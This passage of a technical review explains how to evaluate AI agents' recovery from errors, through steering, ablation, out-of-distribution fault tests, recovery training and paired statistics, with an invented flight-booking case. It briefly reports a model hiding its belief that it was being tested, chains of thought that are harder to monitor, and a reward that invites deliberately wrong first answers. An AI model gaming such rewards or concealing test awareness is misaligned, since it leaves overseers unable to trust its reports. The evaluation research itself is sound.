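An internal state that controls backtracking does not necessarily control recovery from errors. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three models with 32 billion parameters on maths, science and general knowledge. The models proposed an answer about eight times per run, but in about 87% of runs they proposed the same answer every time, so most of this backtracking did not correct the answer.

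The researchers asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after a proposal, then used the high-confidence and low-confidence cases to compute a direction in the model's internal states. Adding this direction at the end of a proposal lowered the probability that the next word would be a word like "wait" or "but" by 22 to 34 percentage points. Subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points. When they started steering at an answer in the middle of a run and continued from there, adding the direction led to 4.2 fewer proposals on average and subtracting it led to 4.8 more.

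Confidence therefore affects whether these models go back over their work. Raising confidence slightly from the start also lowered one model's accuracy on competition maths from 80.8% to 75.8%, perhaps because the model skipped checks it needed.

Cheng and colleagues caution that a model may not naturally use the direction as strongly as steering does. In some unsteered runs, the model also resigned itself to an answer because it had already spent so long.

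An evaluator could adapt this experiment by using the direction to lower the booking agent's confidence while it reads either a stale fare or a current one. If the agent rejects both more often, the direction controls general suspicion. If the agent rejects mainly the stale fare, the direction probably works together with evidence of the error.

### One mechanism or several

An agent with tools has to decide whether to call one, ask the user for more information, answer directly or decline. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) steered these decisions in seven models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters. They computed a separate steering direction for each kind of mistake, such as calling a tool when the agent should have declined.

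With directions that matched the kind of mistake, Phi-3.5-mini made a net 55 more correct decisions on the test set. It made 17 fewer with directions for a different kind of mistake and 14 more with random directions. This is evidence against a single internal cause for all tool-use mistakes. The causes may still overlap, since the directions for three kinds of mistake in another model had cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.71.

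Steering also did damage that the net gain of 55 doesn't show. The system steered only when a probe flagged a likely mistake, but the probe also flagged 93 correct decisions, and steering made 52 of them wrong. Probe accuracy didn't show which layers to steer either, because probes worked about equally well across the middle layers, while steering was much less effective in some of them.

A model's ability to detect errors may generalise further than its ability to correct them. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, the detection signal carried over to other tasks, but the directions that predicted whether the model could correct an error were almost unrelated across tasks. An agent built on such a model might detect an unfamiliar error but be unable to correct it.

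### Why a part that matters can look idle

Ablation, or removing part of a network, can understate how much that part matters, because networks often compensate for what they lose. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) removed single attention layers, which move information between tokens, from a language model as it recalled facts. Another layer then made up for some of the loss.

Suppose the main part of the booking agent's model that detects stale fares adds 6 units of evidence that a fare is stale, and a backup part adds 1. When the evaluator removes the main part, the backup's contribution rises to 5. The total falls only from 7 to 5, so the main part seems to have contributed 2 units, although it contributed 6. If the agent needs 4 units to reject the fare, removing the main part doesn't change its behaviour.

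Something like this happened in the trivia experiment. Ablating the site that was sufficient to restore error detection had no noticeable effect, because another site carried the same information in the middle layers. Anyone who had tried only that ablation would have concluded that the site played no part in error detection.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that a network's capacity to compensate for a damaged part exists before any ablation, and that a crude ablation only reveals it. On this view, setting a part to zero and setting it to its average weaken it in the same way but by different amounts. Whether or not this is right, the evaluator should weaken a part by several amounts and remove suspected backups together.

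Ablation can still give a clear positive result. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a number puzzle using DeepSeek-R1's method. Disabling as few as three of its attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, stopped it from verifying its answers. The model did only one task and always wrote its reasoning in the same structured way, so finding a few such heads in a general agent would be much harder.

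### What current tools can do

Even developers with full access to their models can't yet explain a whole decision. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes how Anthropic's team moved from its long-standing aim of fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could help within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text have made more progress, and Anthropic uses monitors based on them, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

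*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces one such tool, the natural language autoencoder. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. If the tool described the booking agent as "noticing an outdated price", the evaluator would have a good hypothesis to test by steering or ablation.

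The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than its predecessor's. But outside evaluators can rarely access the activations of such models, and most of the experiments above used open models with 72 billion parameters or fewer.

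### The test still wanted

The most informative experiment would alter one internal cause in a working agent and measure recovery across several types of fault. Li and Li ran a similar experiment, but they steered decisions made before any tool had run, so their agents had no fault to recover from.

For the booking agent, the evaluator could compare pairs of runs that differ only in whether the fare is stale, and look for a direction in the model's internal states that separates the two. The evaluator should then keep that direction and the steering strengths fixed while weakening the signal in new runs with stale fares, incomplete search results, false booking confirmations and expired logins. Repeating the test with random directions of the same size would show how much any disturbance of that size affects the agent, and weakening the signal in runs without these faults would show whether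 the agent can still do its job.

| Effect of weakening the signal | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Recovery falls for all four faults, and clean runs stay the same. | The faults share a mechanism that the agent uses to recover. |
| Recovery falls only for stale fares. | The mechanism is specific to stale fares. |
| Recovery and success in clean runs fall together. | The alteration damaged the agent generally. |
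| Nothing changes. | The agent doesn't use the signal, or another part compensates. |

The evaluator should also strengthen the signal. If the agent then rejects correct fares as readily as stale ones, it has become more suspicious but no better at finding errors. The evaluator should examine expired logins separately because they come with an error message. The agent might still recover from them when its recovery from the three silent faults drops sharply, which would suggest that it has one mechanism for reading error messages and another for noticing inconsistencies.

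## Testing recovery on unfamiliar errors

An evaluator without access to a model's internal states can still test reach directly by giving the agent faults unlike those it has met before. In an out-of-distribution test, the tasks or faults differ in a stated way from those the developers used to train or tune the agent. The difference must be stated because an agent can be ready for one kind of novelty and not another. Suppose a booking agent trained on flight-service outages also copes when a hotel service goes down. It can evidently handle a new tool but may still fail on a new kind of fault.

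### What to change

| Change | Familiar case | New case | A drop suggests that recovery depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of fault | The price service is down. | The login has expired. | Responses that suit only outages |
| Wording | "Service unavailable" | "The fare desk is closed for now" | Particular phrases |
| Tool | Flight prices | Seat maps | Habits tied to one tool |
| Domain | Booking travel | Filing expense claims | Knowledge of travel |
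| Persistence | The outage clears after one retry. | The outage lasts for the whole run. | Retrying |
| Number of faults | An outage | An outage, then a stale fare | Having time and calls to spare |
| Who made the error | The agent copied the wrong fare. | Another agent handed over the wrong fare. | Who wrote the faulty text |

If the evaluator changes the tool and the wording together, a drop in recovery could come from either. Testing the seven changes one at a time takes eight sets of runs, including the familiar case, while testing every combination would take 128. A few combinations are worth adding at the end, because faults in live use are often new in more than one way.

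A new kind of fault often needs a new response too, so the agent must both recognize the fault and work out how to fix it. To separate these difficulties, the evaluator can choose a new fault that a familiar response would fix, as with ToolMaze's silent transient faults. For example, a dropped connection might make the price tool return an empty list of flights, and calling the tool again would fix the problem.

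Changes that look superficial can affect whether an agent recovers. *OrchestraBench* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of calculations in which each step used the previous result, and injected faults through the prompt. The agent recovered from every tool failure by doing the calculations itself, but from only 70% when the task was reframed in a business setting. Recovery from ambiguous instructions rose from 30% to 40%, but with 30 runs per fault, as in the main experiment, that rise would be only three runs.

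### Measuring retention

A simple way to summarise the result is

retention = recovery rate on new faults ÷ recovery rate on familiar faults.

Both recovery rates should count only runs in which the agent encountered the fault, on tasks it solves when there is no fault. An agent that recovers from 80% of outages and 40% of expired logins has a retention of 0.5, the second rate divided by the first.

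The ratio can make a weak agent look good. An agent that recovers from 30% of familiar faults and 27% of new ones has a retention of 0.9, even though the first agent recovers more often from both. Reports should therefore give both rates alongside the ratio. An agent can also score well by giving up whenever anything looks odd, if stopping happens to be the right response to the new faults. Runs with harmless changes would expose this, because the agent would stop when it should continue.

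A more serious problem is that the new faults may simply be harder. The same problem affected the ReInBench gap between later errors of the same type and of a different type. An evaluator who has a version of the agent from before its recovery training can check for this by comparing the two versions. Suppose the earlier version recovered from 50% of familiar faults and 25% of new ones, and the trained version recovers from 80% and 40%. Retention is 0.5 in both, so the new faults were already harder and training raised both rates in proportion. If the trained version had stayed at 25% on the new faults, retention would have fallen to 0.31, which would suggest that training taught the agent something specific to the familiar ones.

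With permission to tune the agent, the evaluator can remove the problem by using the same faults on both sides of the ratio:

recovery on new faults after tuning on familiar ones ÷ recovery on those same new faults after tuning on them.

A ratio close to 1 means tuning on the familiar faults was nearly as useful as tuning on the new ones. The evaluator should still check that tuning helped at all, because the ratio would also be 1 if neither round of tuning had any effect.

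Small samples make any of these ratios imprecise. If an agent recovers in 32 of 40 runs with familiar faults and 20 of 40 with new ones, its retention (the second rate divided by the first) is 0.63. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.44 to 0.88, assuming the runs are independent.

Results in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) allow this kind of calculation. The researchers planted errors in seven models' solutions to grade-school maths problems and to new versions of those problems, made from templates with the details changed. Six models recovered about as often on the new versions, or slightly more often. DeepSeek-R1 recovered on 90.0% of the originals and 80.0% of the new versions, a retention of 0.89 (80.0 divided by 90.0), although without planted errors it solved the new versions at least as often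 as the originals. Some of its answers were missing, so the drop is only weak evidence that its ability to recover is narrow.

Detection and repair need separate retention figures, because the latent critic's ability to detect errors carried over to unfamiliar tasks more clearly than the benefit of its diagnosis did.

### Keeping the faults out of training

Whether a fault is unfamiliar depends on what the agent has already seen, which outside evaluators rarely know. Developers do know and can keep training and test data apart, but they usually split the data by task rather than by kind of fault.

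In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. None of the 20,000 training tasks appeared in their tests or shared files with them. However, they designed the training data to match the range of errors that agents make in practice, and their test covers the same range. This suits the goal of building a better agent, but the result concerns familiar kinds of error in new tasks. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly assigned everything derived from one workflow to either training or testing. To test recovery from unfamiliar errors, a developer has to leave a whole kind of error out of training, such as every case of stale data, whatever the tool or wording.

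An outside evaluator can create new tasks and faults for the test. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) converted database queries into 4,450 functions that no model had seen, so an agent could not rely on a remembered solution. Faults written after the model's release are safer than published ones, which may enter the next model's training data. The evaluator should keep the new faults private and try each one first on a model that is not being evaluated, because a fault is no longer unfamiliar once it has been used to adjust the prompt or the harness.

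The evaluator should ask the developer which faults the agent practised on. If the developer won't say, the evaluator can report only that the faults were unpublished or that the operator didn't use them in its own tuning.

### Why training makes recovery narrow

The simplest way to train an agent is to have it imitate an expert's actions in recorded runs. Good experts make few mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. When the agent makes a mistake, it reaches a situation its training didn't cover, where another mistake is more likely.

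Suppose an imitator departs from the expert's path with probability ε at each step, and after its first departure gets every remaining step wrong. In a run of T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is at most

εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1) ÷ 2,

which grows with the square of the length of the run. If ε is 0.1% and T is 100, this comes to about five wrong steps. An agent that got back on course after each wrong step would average 0.1.

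Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). The learner acts, an expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner trains again on all the examples collected. Repeating this gives the learner practice in the situations that its own mistakes create. The expected error then grows only in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task, provided that the expert could recover from those mistakes with little loss. This condition fails, for example, when a booking agent has already bought a non-refundable ticket.

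*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) showed that language models had the same trouble with recorded corrections. A model trained on pairs of wrong and corrected answers got better at correcting recorded first attempts, but not the first attempts it produced after training. The paper introduced a method called SCoRe, which instead has the model make two attempts at each problem and rewards it based on what it writes.

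Practising on its own attempts gives the model a different shortcut. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second attempts are right and 0 if they are wrong, and suppose the reward adds a bonus for improvement:

r₁ + r₂ + 2(r₂ − r₁).

Two right answers earn a reward of 2, but a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3. A model could therefore learn to give a wrong first answer and then correct it to get the higher reward. SCoRe limits this with an initial training stage that keeps first attempts close to the original model's. If an agent has had recovery training, the evaluator should compare how many errors it makes in clean runs before and after that training. If it now makes more errors and recovers from most of them, the recovery rate makes the agent look better than it is.

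### Recovery training in 2026

Recent methods reuse DAgger's idea of collecting training data from situations that agents reach by making mistakes. Bu and colleagues had three agents attempt each task many times and built a tree of the runs. They reran the agent from fragile points on successful branches to find new errors. On failed branches, they went back to the error and had a model attempt a recovery, using advice drawn from neighbouring runs.

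They tested the results on GUI-RobustEval, a set of 1,216 cases that cover 11 types of error. In each case, the agent takes over a run up to five steps after the mistake. To compare sources of training data, the researchers trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 100,000 examples each time:

| Training data | Noticed the error | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations without corrections | 15.6% | 10.4% |
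| Human demonstrations, with a tenth replaced by corrections of human errors | 17.2% | 11.5% |
| Human demonstrations, with a tenth replaced by corrections of agents' errors | 26.6% | 19.5% |
| Agents' runs, with a tenth replaced by corrections of agents' errors | 32.1% | 22.1% |

Changing only the source of the corrections raised completion from 11.5% to 19.5%. This is good evidence that it matters whose errors an agent practises on, though the two sets may also differ in quality or in the tasks they cover. The errors came from agents other than the one in training, so the method doesn't completely close the gap between the errors an agent practises on and those it makes itself. The researchers plan to repeat the process with the improved model.

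More practice at correcting errors can make a model worse at ordinary tasks. When Bu and colleagues raised the share of corrections from 10% to 30%, success on ordinary tasks fell from 21.4% to 14.8%, which was lower than with no corrections. They suggest that the model had begun to reflect unproductively. An evaluator who tested only runs containing errors could miss this drop.

Hu and colleagues extended the approach to longer work that spans several applications, where the median error took 17 steps to become evident. They let Qwen3.5-35B-A3B continue from failed runs with hints about the error, kept the continuations that completed the task, and used a teacher model when it produced none. They then removed the hints and trained the model on 8,577 of these recoveries. When tested on its own failures in new workflows, the trained model explicitly recognised an error in 35.2% of runs, up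 from 19.9% before training. Training on the same amount of text from successful runs raised the share only to 23.6%, so most of the gain came from the recoveries rather than extra practice with the applications.

Complete recovery remained rare after training. When the model took over immediately after the mistake, it completed 4.7% of tasks in at least one of three tries, up from 1.2% before training. When it took over 20 or more steps later, it completed none, either before or after training. Across six agents, success was only slightly more common when the agent recognised the error (15.6% of runs) than when it did not (12.2%).

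Every case in that test contains an error, so a model that always reported an error would score 100% for recognition. The trained model also did better when it started tasks from scratch, which is some evidence that it doesn't report errors indiscriminately. Its success rate rose from 24.1% to 34.9% on live-web tasks outside its training environment. But this measures task completion, and doesn't directly show that recovery carried over to the new environment.

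The researchers also report that recovery training transferred to other agents' failures. When taking over immediately after a mistake by Kimi-K3, a much stronger model, the trained model completed 16.6% of tasks, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3 itself. Twenty steps after the mistake, Kimi-K3 completed 23.1% and the trained model 15.2%. Measuring what training contributed would require having the untrained version take over the same runs. The training failures also came from several agents, perhaps including Kimi-K3, so its mistakes may have been familiar to the trained model. *ReTerm* (2026) makes a better comparison for agents that work in a computer terminal, resuming a recovery-trained model and a baseline from the same failed state with the same history, but it covers only five selected cases, too few to measure a difference.

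### Training that switches on an existing ability

Some recovery training may carry over widely because the model could already correct errors but rarely did. Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections, over 98% of them from subjects other than maths. On grade-school maths, its blind spot for mistakes in its own output fell from 97.1% to 34.7%. Adding "Wait" after the mistake, with no training, reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3% across the models tested. Both results suggest that the models failed mainly because they lacked a prompt to check, rather than because they lacked knowledge. Even after training, the Llama model reached the right answer from its own faulty start in only 36.3% of these maths problems.

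In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in computer-use agents. They took an agent partway through a successful run, let another policy lead it off course, and checked whether it returned to the earlier state. Agents that carried on with the task rarely did. When the researchers gave a dedicated recovery policy a description of the state to restore, success rose more than tenfold. An agent in use would not normally have that description, so the increase shows what the models can do when someone else has already chosen the state to return to.

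To check the result, they replayed the remaining actions of the original successful run from the recovered state. They counted the recovery as successful if the task still succeeded and the screen matched. This check is useful for unfamiliar faults because the evaluator doesn't have to predict every side effect. However, it can miss damage that doesn't affect the task, such as a deleted file the task never uses. It also gives no credit to an agent that finds a sound new route without going back.

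A low score on new faults can mean that the agent didn't try to recover. The evaluator can check this by repeating the runs with a general warning.

### Planted, inherited and self-made errors

| Error | Where it comes from | Main weakness as a test |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | The evaluator writes it into the run. | It may look out of place or be unusually easy to find. |
| Inherited | Another agent made it in a failed run. | The style is foreign, and the tasks may be harder than average. |
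| Self-made | The agent made it in one of its own runs. | Choosing failed runs selects errors the agent has already missed. |

Silver and colleagues had models continue the opening of a solution, written either by the same model or by a different one, after a third model had put an error into it. On grade-school maths, QwQ 32B Preview, an early reasoning model, reached the right answer in 66.4% of cases when it continued its own text and 24.0% when it continued the other model's. DeepSeek-R1 did about equally well with both (89.3% and 87.0%), and Llama 3.3 70B did slightly better with the other model's text (43.1% and 46.4%). The researchers suggest that QwQ's training had tied its ability to check its work to a particular style of writing. An evaluator who tested QwQ only on its own text would have greatly overestimated how well it recovers from errors in unfamiliar text.

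The error itself came from outside in both settings, and Silver and colleagues warn that this may have made it artificially easy to correct.

Tsui's work shows that results on planted and natural errors can differ widely. The 64.5% blind spot comes from planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. Getting a model to check its work could therefore help much less with natural errors than the results on planted errors suggest.

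Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test of recovery from inherited errors. GPT-4o mini attempted tasks in a computer terminal, and other models took over the runs it had failed. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest of these models from a fresh start, at 34.8%, but came third when it inherited a failed run. GPT-5 scored only 20.2% from a fresh start but came first with inherited failures. *Recovery-Bench*, the paper on the same benchmark, concludes that resilience to what a failed run leaves behind is a distinct measure of performance. These models are now old, but the change in ranking is still a reason not to predict recovery from fresh-start scores.

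The models averaged 26.3% from fresh starts and 11.2% with inherited failures, but the size of this overall drop is harder to interpret. The inherited runs include only tasks that GPT-4o mini had failed, which are probably harder than average. Unless the fresh-start average covers the same tasks, some of the drop comes from this selection.

Letta also varied how much of a failed attempt agents inherited. Agents did worse when they received only the altered files and settings, worse again with a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full record, even though it contains the mistake and so might have helped. An evaluator could test the booking agent the same way, giving it a half-finished booking alone, then with a summary, then with the full record. If the agent struggles only with the full record, it is probably following the earlier reasoning too closely.

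An agent's own errors are the closest to those in live use, but how evaluators collect them affects the result. Hu and colleagues had agents resume their own failed runs at or after the earliest mistake the agent had not undone. GPT-5.5 completed at most 25.5% of tasks from any of these starting points, although it completed 85.0% of the source tasks from a fresh start. The test leaves out every error that GPT-5.5 noticed and fixed the first time, so it measures recovery from the errors the agent finds hardest to catch. A recovery rate from ordinary traces, such as those in ReInBench, also includes errors that are easier to catch.

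The evaluator can isolate the effect of who made the error by taking one real mistake and varying only its source. For example, if the booking agent once misread $340 as $240, the evaluator can put the same wrong figure in the agent's own notes, in a handover from another agent, or in a message from the traveller, while keeping the payment page the same.

### Finding another route

Agents also need to recover from unfamiliar errors they didn't cause, such as an outside service failing permanently. Wang, Hager and colleagues tested this with 830 questions that each had at least two solutions using different functions. When the agent called a function that would have worked, the benchmark disabled that function and returned a message such as "function_987 is currently unavailable. Please try a different function."

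Even with such a clear message, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.5% to 38.4% for GPT-4o. Larger models were more accurate overall but lost about as much when functions failed. No reasoning models were tested, and all the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current agents may do considerably better.

The agents had to search through 4,450 functions, and in 53% to 66% of failed runs the right one never appeared in their search results. When the researchers listed only the three relevant functions in the prompt, the outages reduced Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy only slightly, so the agent could respond to the fault when it was shown the alternative. Much of the apparent poor recovery in the full test is therefore poor search, and an evaluator who compares two faults should keep the number of available tools the same.

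In another experiment, the researchers left the models only functions that could not solve the problem. Llama 3.3 70B often stopped early, but Qwen 2.5 72B tended to keep trying. Persistence is wasted unless another route exists, so a test of unfamiliar faults needs some cases with another route and some without.

### Choosing repairs from past failures

A developer can also change the harness instead of training the model. *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DARC, a method that chooses repairs based on failures on a set of development tasks. A language model first identifies the most common kind of failure. DARC then rules out repairs that don't suit that kind of failure, selects the best remaining one using results on training tasks, and locks in that choice before the final test.

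In simulated household tasks, the usual failure was an action that the situation didn't allow, so the repair ranked the available actions and showed the agent the top 12. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, success on unseen household tasks rose from 39.6% to 90.3%. For data from financial filings, the usual failure was a wrong format, so the repair showed the agent worked examples. Accuracy rose from 38.0% without help to 94.5% with this repair, compared with 80.5% with a broad set of advice. A repair meant for another kind of failure didn't help, with accuracy at 37.8%.

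The gain on household tasks depended on combining recovery instructions with a shortlist of actions. Of 134 tasks, the agent solved 53 without help, 52 with the instructions alone, 58 with the shortlist alone and 119 with both. The shortlist is part of the harness and removes most impossible actions before the agent can choose them. Much of the gain therefore comes from preventing errors, and it is little evidence of whether the agent recognises them.

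Diagnosis contributed less than the title suggests. The success rate on household tasks was 99.3% with diagnosis and 98.5% when the researchers skipped it and searched all the available repairs, a difference that could be chance. Both figures are higher than the 90.3% because both versions could try several repairs in turn. Diagnosis did cut the number of repair plans to search from 400 to 40.

The researchers tested transfer between two financial tasks by choosing a repair on one and using it on the other, in both directions. They compared each result with that of a repair chosen for the target task, which keeps difficulty constant. The transferred repairs did nearly as well, with ratios of 89.5 ÷ 90.0 = 0.99 and 96.0 ÷ 99.0 = 0.97. This is good evidence of transfer between tasks that share a kind of failure, but the researchers say transfer to new kinds of failure remains an open question.

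Results on AppWorld, where agents work across several everyday apps, are less encouraging. It has a normal and a harder set of test tasks. The table divides each method's success rate on the harder set by its rate on the normal set:

| Model | No added help | Broad advice | DARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

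With all three models, broad advice kept more of its success on the harder tasks than DARC did, and with both Qwen models it also had the higher success rate on those tasks. DARC was far ahead on the normal tasks, so its success rate had further to fall. Still, one would expect this pattern if repairs chosen from past failures fit those failures closely and help less elsewhere.

When DARC tries several repairs in turn, as in AppWorld, it moves to the next only after the previous one fails the benchmark's own check. A live agent has no such check and may not be able to undo a failed repair before trying another.

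A convincing test of transfer would leave out one kind of failure at a time. For the booking agent, the developer could choose repairs using outages, expired logins and empty search results, then test that choice unchanged on stale fares, without telling the agent whether an attempt had worked. The developer should repeat the same runs with no repair, broad advice, a deliberately mismatched repair, and a repair chosen using stale fares. If the original choice does nearly as well as the repair chosen using stale fares and clearly beats the other three, without worsening runs that have no faults, the gain has transferred to a new kind of fault. If the mismatched repair does just as well, the agent probably benefited from the extra attempt or text.

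## Reaching a verdict, with a worked assessment

Each test described so far rules out some explanations of a recovery but not others. To reach a verdict, the evaluator looks for the explanation that fits all the results. The invented case below shows how this works.

### An invented case

Agents A and B book flights with the same tools. Both solved the same 200 tasks in a run without faults. The evaluator then runs four versions of each task with faults added.

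| Version | What happens | A recovers | B recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fault | The price tool returns yesterday's fare, with its old update time. A second call returns today's fare. | 160 (80%) | 150 (75%) |
| Evidence removed | The same, but the update time looks current and the payment page repeats the old fare until the agent calls the price tool again. | 150 (75%) | 30 (15%) |
| Persistent fault | Every call to the price tool returns yesterday's fare, with its old update time. The airline's site has the right one. | 20 (10%) | 120 (60%) |
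| New fault family | The booking tool reports a booking it did not make. A look-up reveals this, and booking again fixes it. | 50 (25%) | 110 (55%) |

In the second version, nothing reveals the fault before the agent makes a second call, so an agent that recovers must have made that call for some other reason. The effect of evidence is the recovery rate with evidence minus the rate without it:

A: 80% − 75% = 5 points,

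B: 75% − 15% = 60 points.

Retention on the new fault family is:

A: 25% ÷ 80% = 0.31,

B: 55% ÷ 75% = 0.73.

### The gap on the familiar fault

An evaluator who ran only the first version would see A ahead by five points. If all the runs are independent, the standard error of that gap is

√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 200 + 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200) ≈ 4.2 points,

which gives a 95% interval of roughly −3 to 13 points. Either agent could be the better one at recovering from this fault.

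Published comparisons can be just as uncertain. In *ReliabilityBench*, ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. The interval for the difference in their recovery rates is about −3 to 31 percentage points. That assumes all 99 faults were independent, but they came from only 20 tasks, so the interval should probably be wider.

A and B attempted the same tasks, so the evaluator can do better by comparing them task by task. McNemar's test uses only the tasks on which exactly one agent recovered. If A alone recovered on b tasks and B alone on c, then

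z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c),

and a value beyond ±1.96 would occur about 5% of the time if the agents were equally good. The totals of 160 and 150 don't determine the result. If A alone recovered on 30 tasks and B alone on 20, z is 1.4 and the gap could easily be chance. If the numbers were 12 and 2, z would be 2.7 and chance would be an unlikely explanation. A report therefore has to give both numbers.

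The choice between versions of the McNemar test matters when few tasks differ in outcome. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the traditional exact version too cautious. They recommend a variant called mid-p, which never exceeded its stated 5% error rate in 9,595 scenarios.

Pairing can also save money by reducing the number of questions needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reanalysed 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard and found that the unpaired method needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

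But even the 12 to 2 split would show only that A recovers from this fault more often, and would give no evidence about why.

### Repeated runs and related tasks

Rerunning an agent on the same tasks can change its score by as much as the gap between A and B. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54% of the variance in its agents' scores to run-to-run noise.

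In the coding experiment, scores still varied when the model's temperature was set to zero, which makes it always pick its most probable output. One agent's average success rate also fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. The evaluator should test at the temperature the live system uses and repeat the runs.

Repeats can also show how consistent an agent is. A recovery rate of 80% could mean that A always recovers on 160 tasks and never on the other 40, or that it has an 80% chance on every task. In the second case, it would recover five times out of five on only about a third of the tasks (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%).

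For measuring an average, however, new tasks are usually worth more than repeats. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of an average score over n tasks, each run K times, as

(variance between tasks + variance between runs ÷ K) ÷ n.

In Miller's example, where task difficulty is spread evenly, the two variances are 1/12 and 1/6. For the same 200 runs, testing 200 tasks once each gives a standard error of 3.5 points, while testing 50 tasks four times each gives 5.0. Repeats also should not count as extra tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* averages three repeats into one score per task before comparing two systems, so its five tasks yield five pairs of scores.

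Tasks can also be less independent than they look. Suppose the 200 booking tasks come from 40 templates, with five variations of each. If outcomes within a template have a correlation of 0.5, the variance rises by a factor of

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3,

and the interval for the first gap widens to about −9 to 19 points. This is a realistic size of correction. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. A simple remedy is to resample whole templates, with all their tasks and runs, when computing an interval.

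The same reasoning limits what the evaluator can conclude from the last row of the case, which covers 200 tasks but only one new fault family. If the runs are independent, B's retention lies between about 0.63 and 0.85 and A's between 0.24 and 0.40, so B's recovery clearly carries over better to false booking confirmations. But one fault family gives only one data point on how B handles new kinds of fault.

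### How sure the effect of evidence is

The evaluator can use the same method to compare each agent's recoveries with and without the evidence. Suppose A recovers on 25 tasks only when the evidence is present and on 15 only when it is absent. The evidence then raises A's recovery rate by five points, with an interval of about −1 to 11. If the counts for B are 124 and 4, the effect is 60 points, with an interval of 53 to 67. If the tasks come in templates and the variance triples, B's interval widens only to 47 to 73.

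A's result doesn't prove that evidence has no effect on it. To claim that the effect is negligible, the evaluator must say in advance how large an effect would matter and then show that the whole interval falls below that size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes such bounds before testing. With a bound of 15 points, A passes if the 200 tasks are independent. It narrowly fails if they come from shared templates, because its interval then runs from about −6 to 16.

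Small studies often can't support a claim of no effect. Panthi and Abdelfattah calculated that the comparisons in which they found no difference could have missed effects of 17 to 23 points. In one of them, agents completed 35 of 50 retail tasks both with and without a notice about the fault, but they completed nine tasks only with the notice and nine others only without it.

### The tasks left out

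The case uses only tasks that both agents solved in clean runs. Those tasks are probably easier than the rest, and recovery may be easier on them too.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured this bias in a related setting. They gave a model 1,000 arithmetic problems, then a version of each with one intermediate value changed. The model answered 50.7% of the changed versions correctly. Among problems it had solved in their original form, the figure was 58.1%, which is 7.4 points higher. Adapted to recovery, their formula is

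bias = covariance of recovery and clean success ÷ share of tasks solved clean.

Suppose the booking tasks came from a pool of 250, and B removed the stale fare in only 10 of the 50 excluded tasks. Its recovery rate over the whole pool is 160 ÷ 250 = 64%, so the 75% overstates the rate for the pool by 11 points. To find this out, the evaluator has to grade whether the agent removed the error, which is possible even when the task fails for another reason. Pan and Pan advise using every case where the outcome is measurable, and otherwise stating which cases the score describes.

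Because the tasks were selected by a single clean run, some of those 200 successes were lucky. If the agent would solve only 92% of the same tasks in a second clean run, some failures in the faulted runs would have happened without the fault. The evaluator should therefore choose tasks with one clean run and compare the faulted runs against a fresh one.

### Which explanations survive

A's results fit a simple routine of calling the price tool twice and using the second answer. This works whenever a second call clears the fault, whether or not there is evidence of the fault. It fails when the fault persists, and it does nothing about a false booking confirmation.

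The version with the persistent fault also rules out two other explanations for most of A's recoveries. If A already knew the right fares, or if the wrong fare didn't affect the outcome, A would have done well in that version too.

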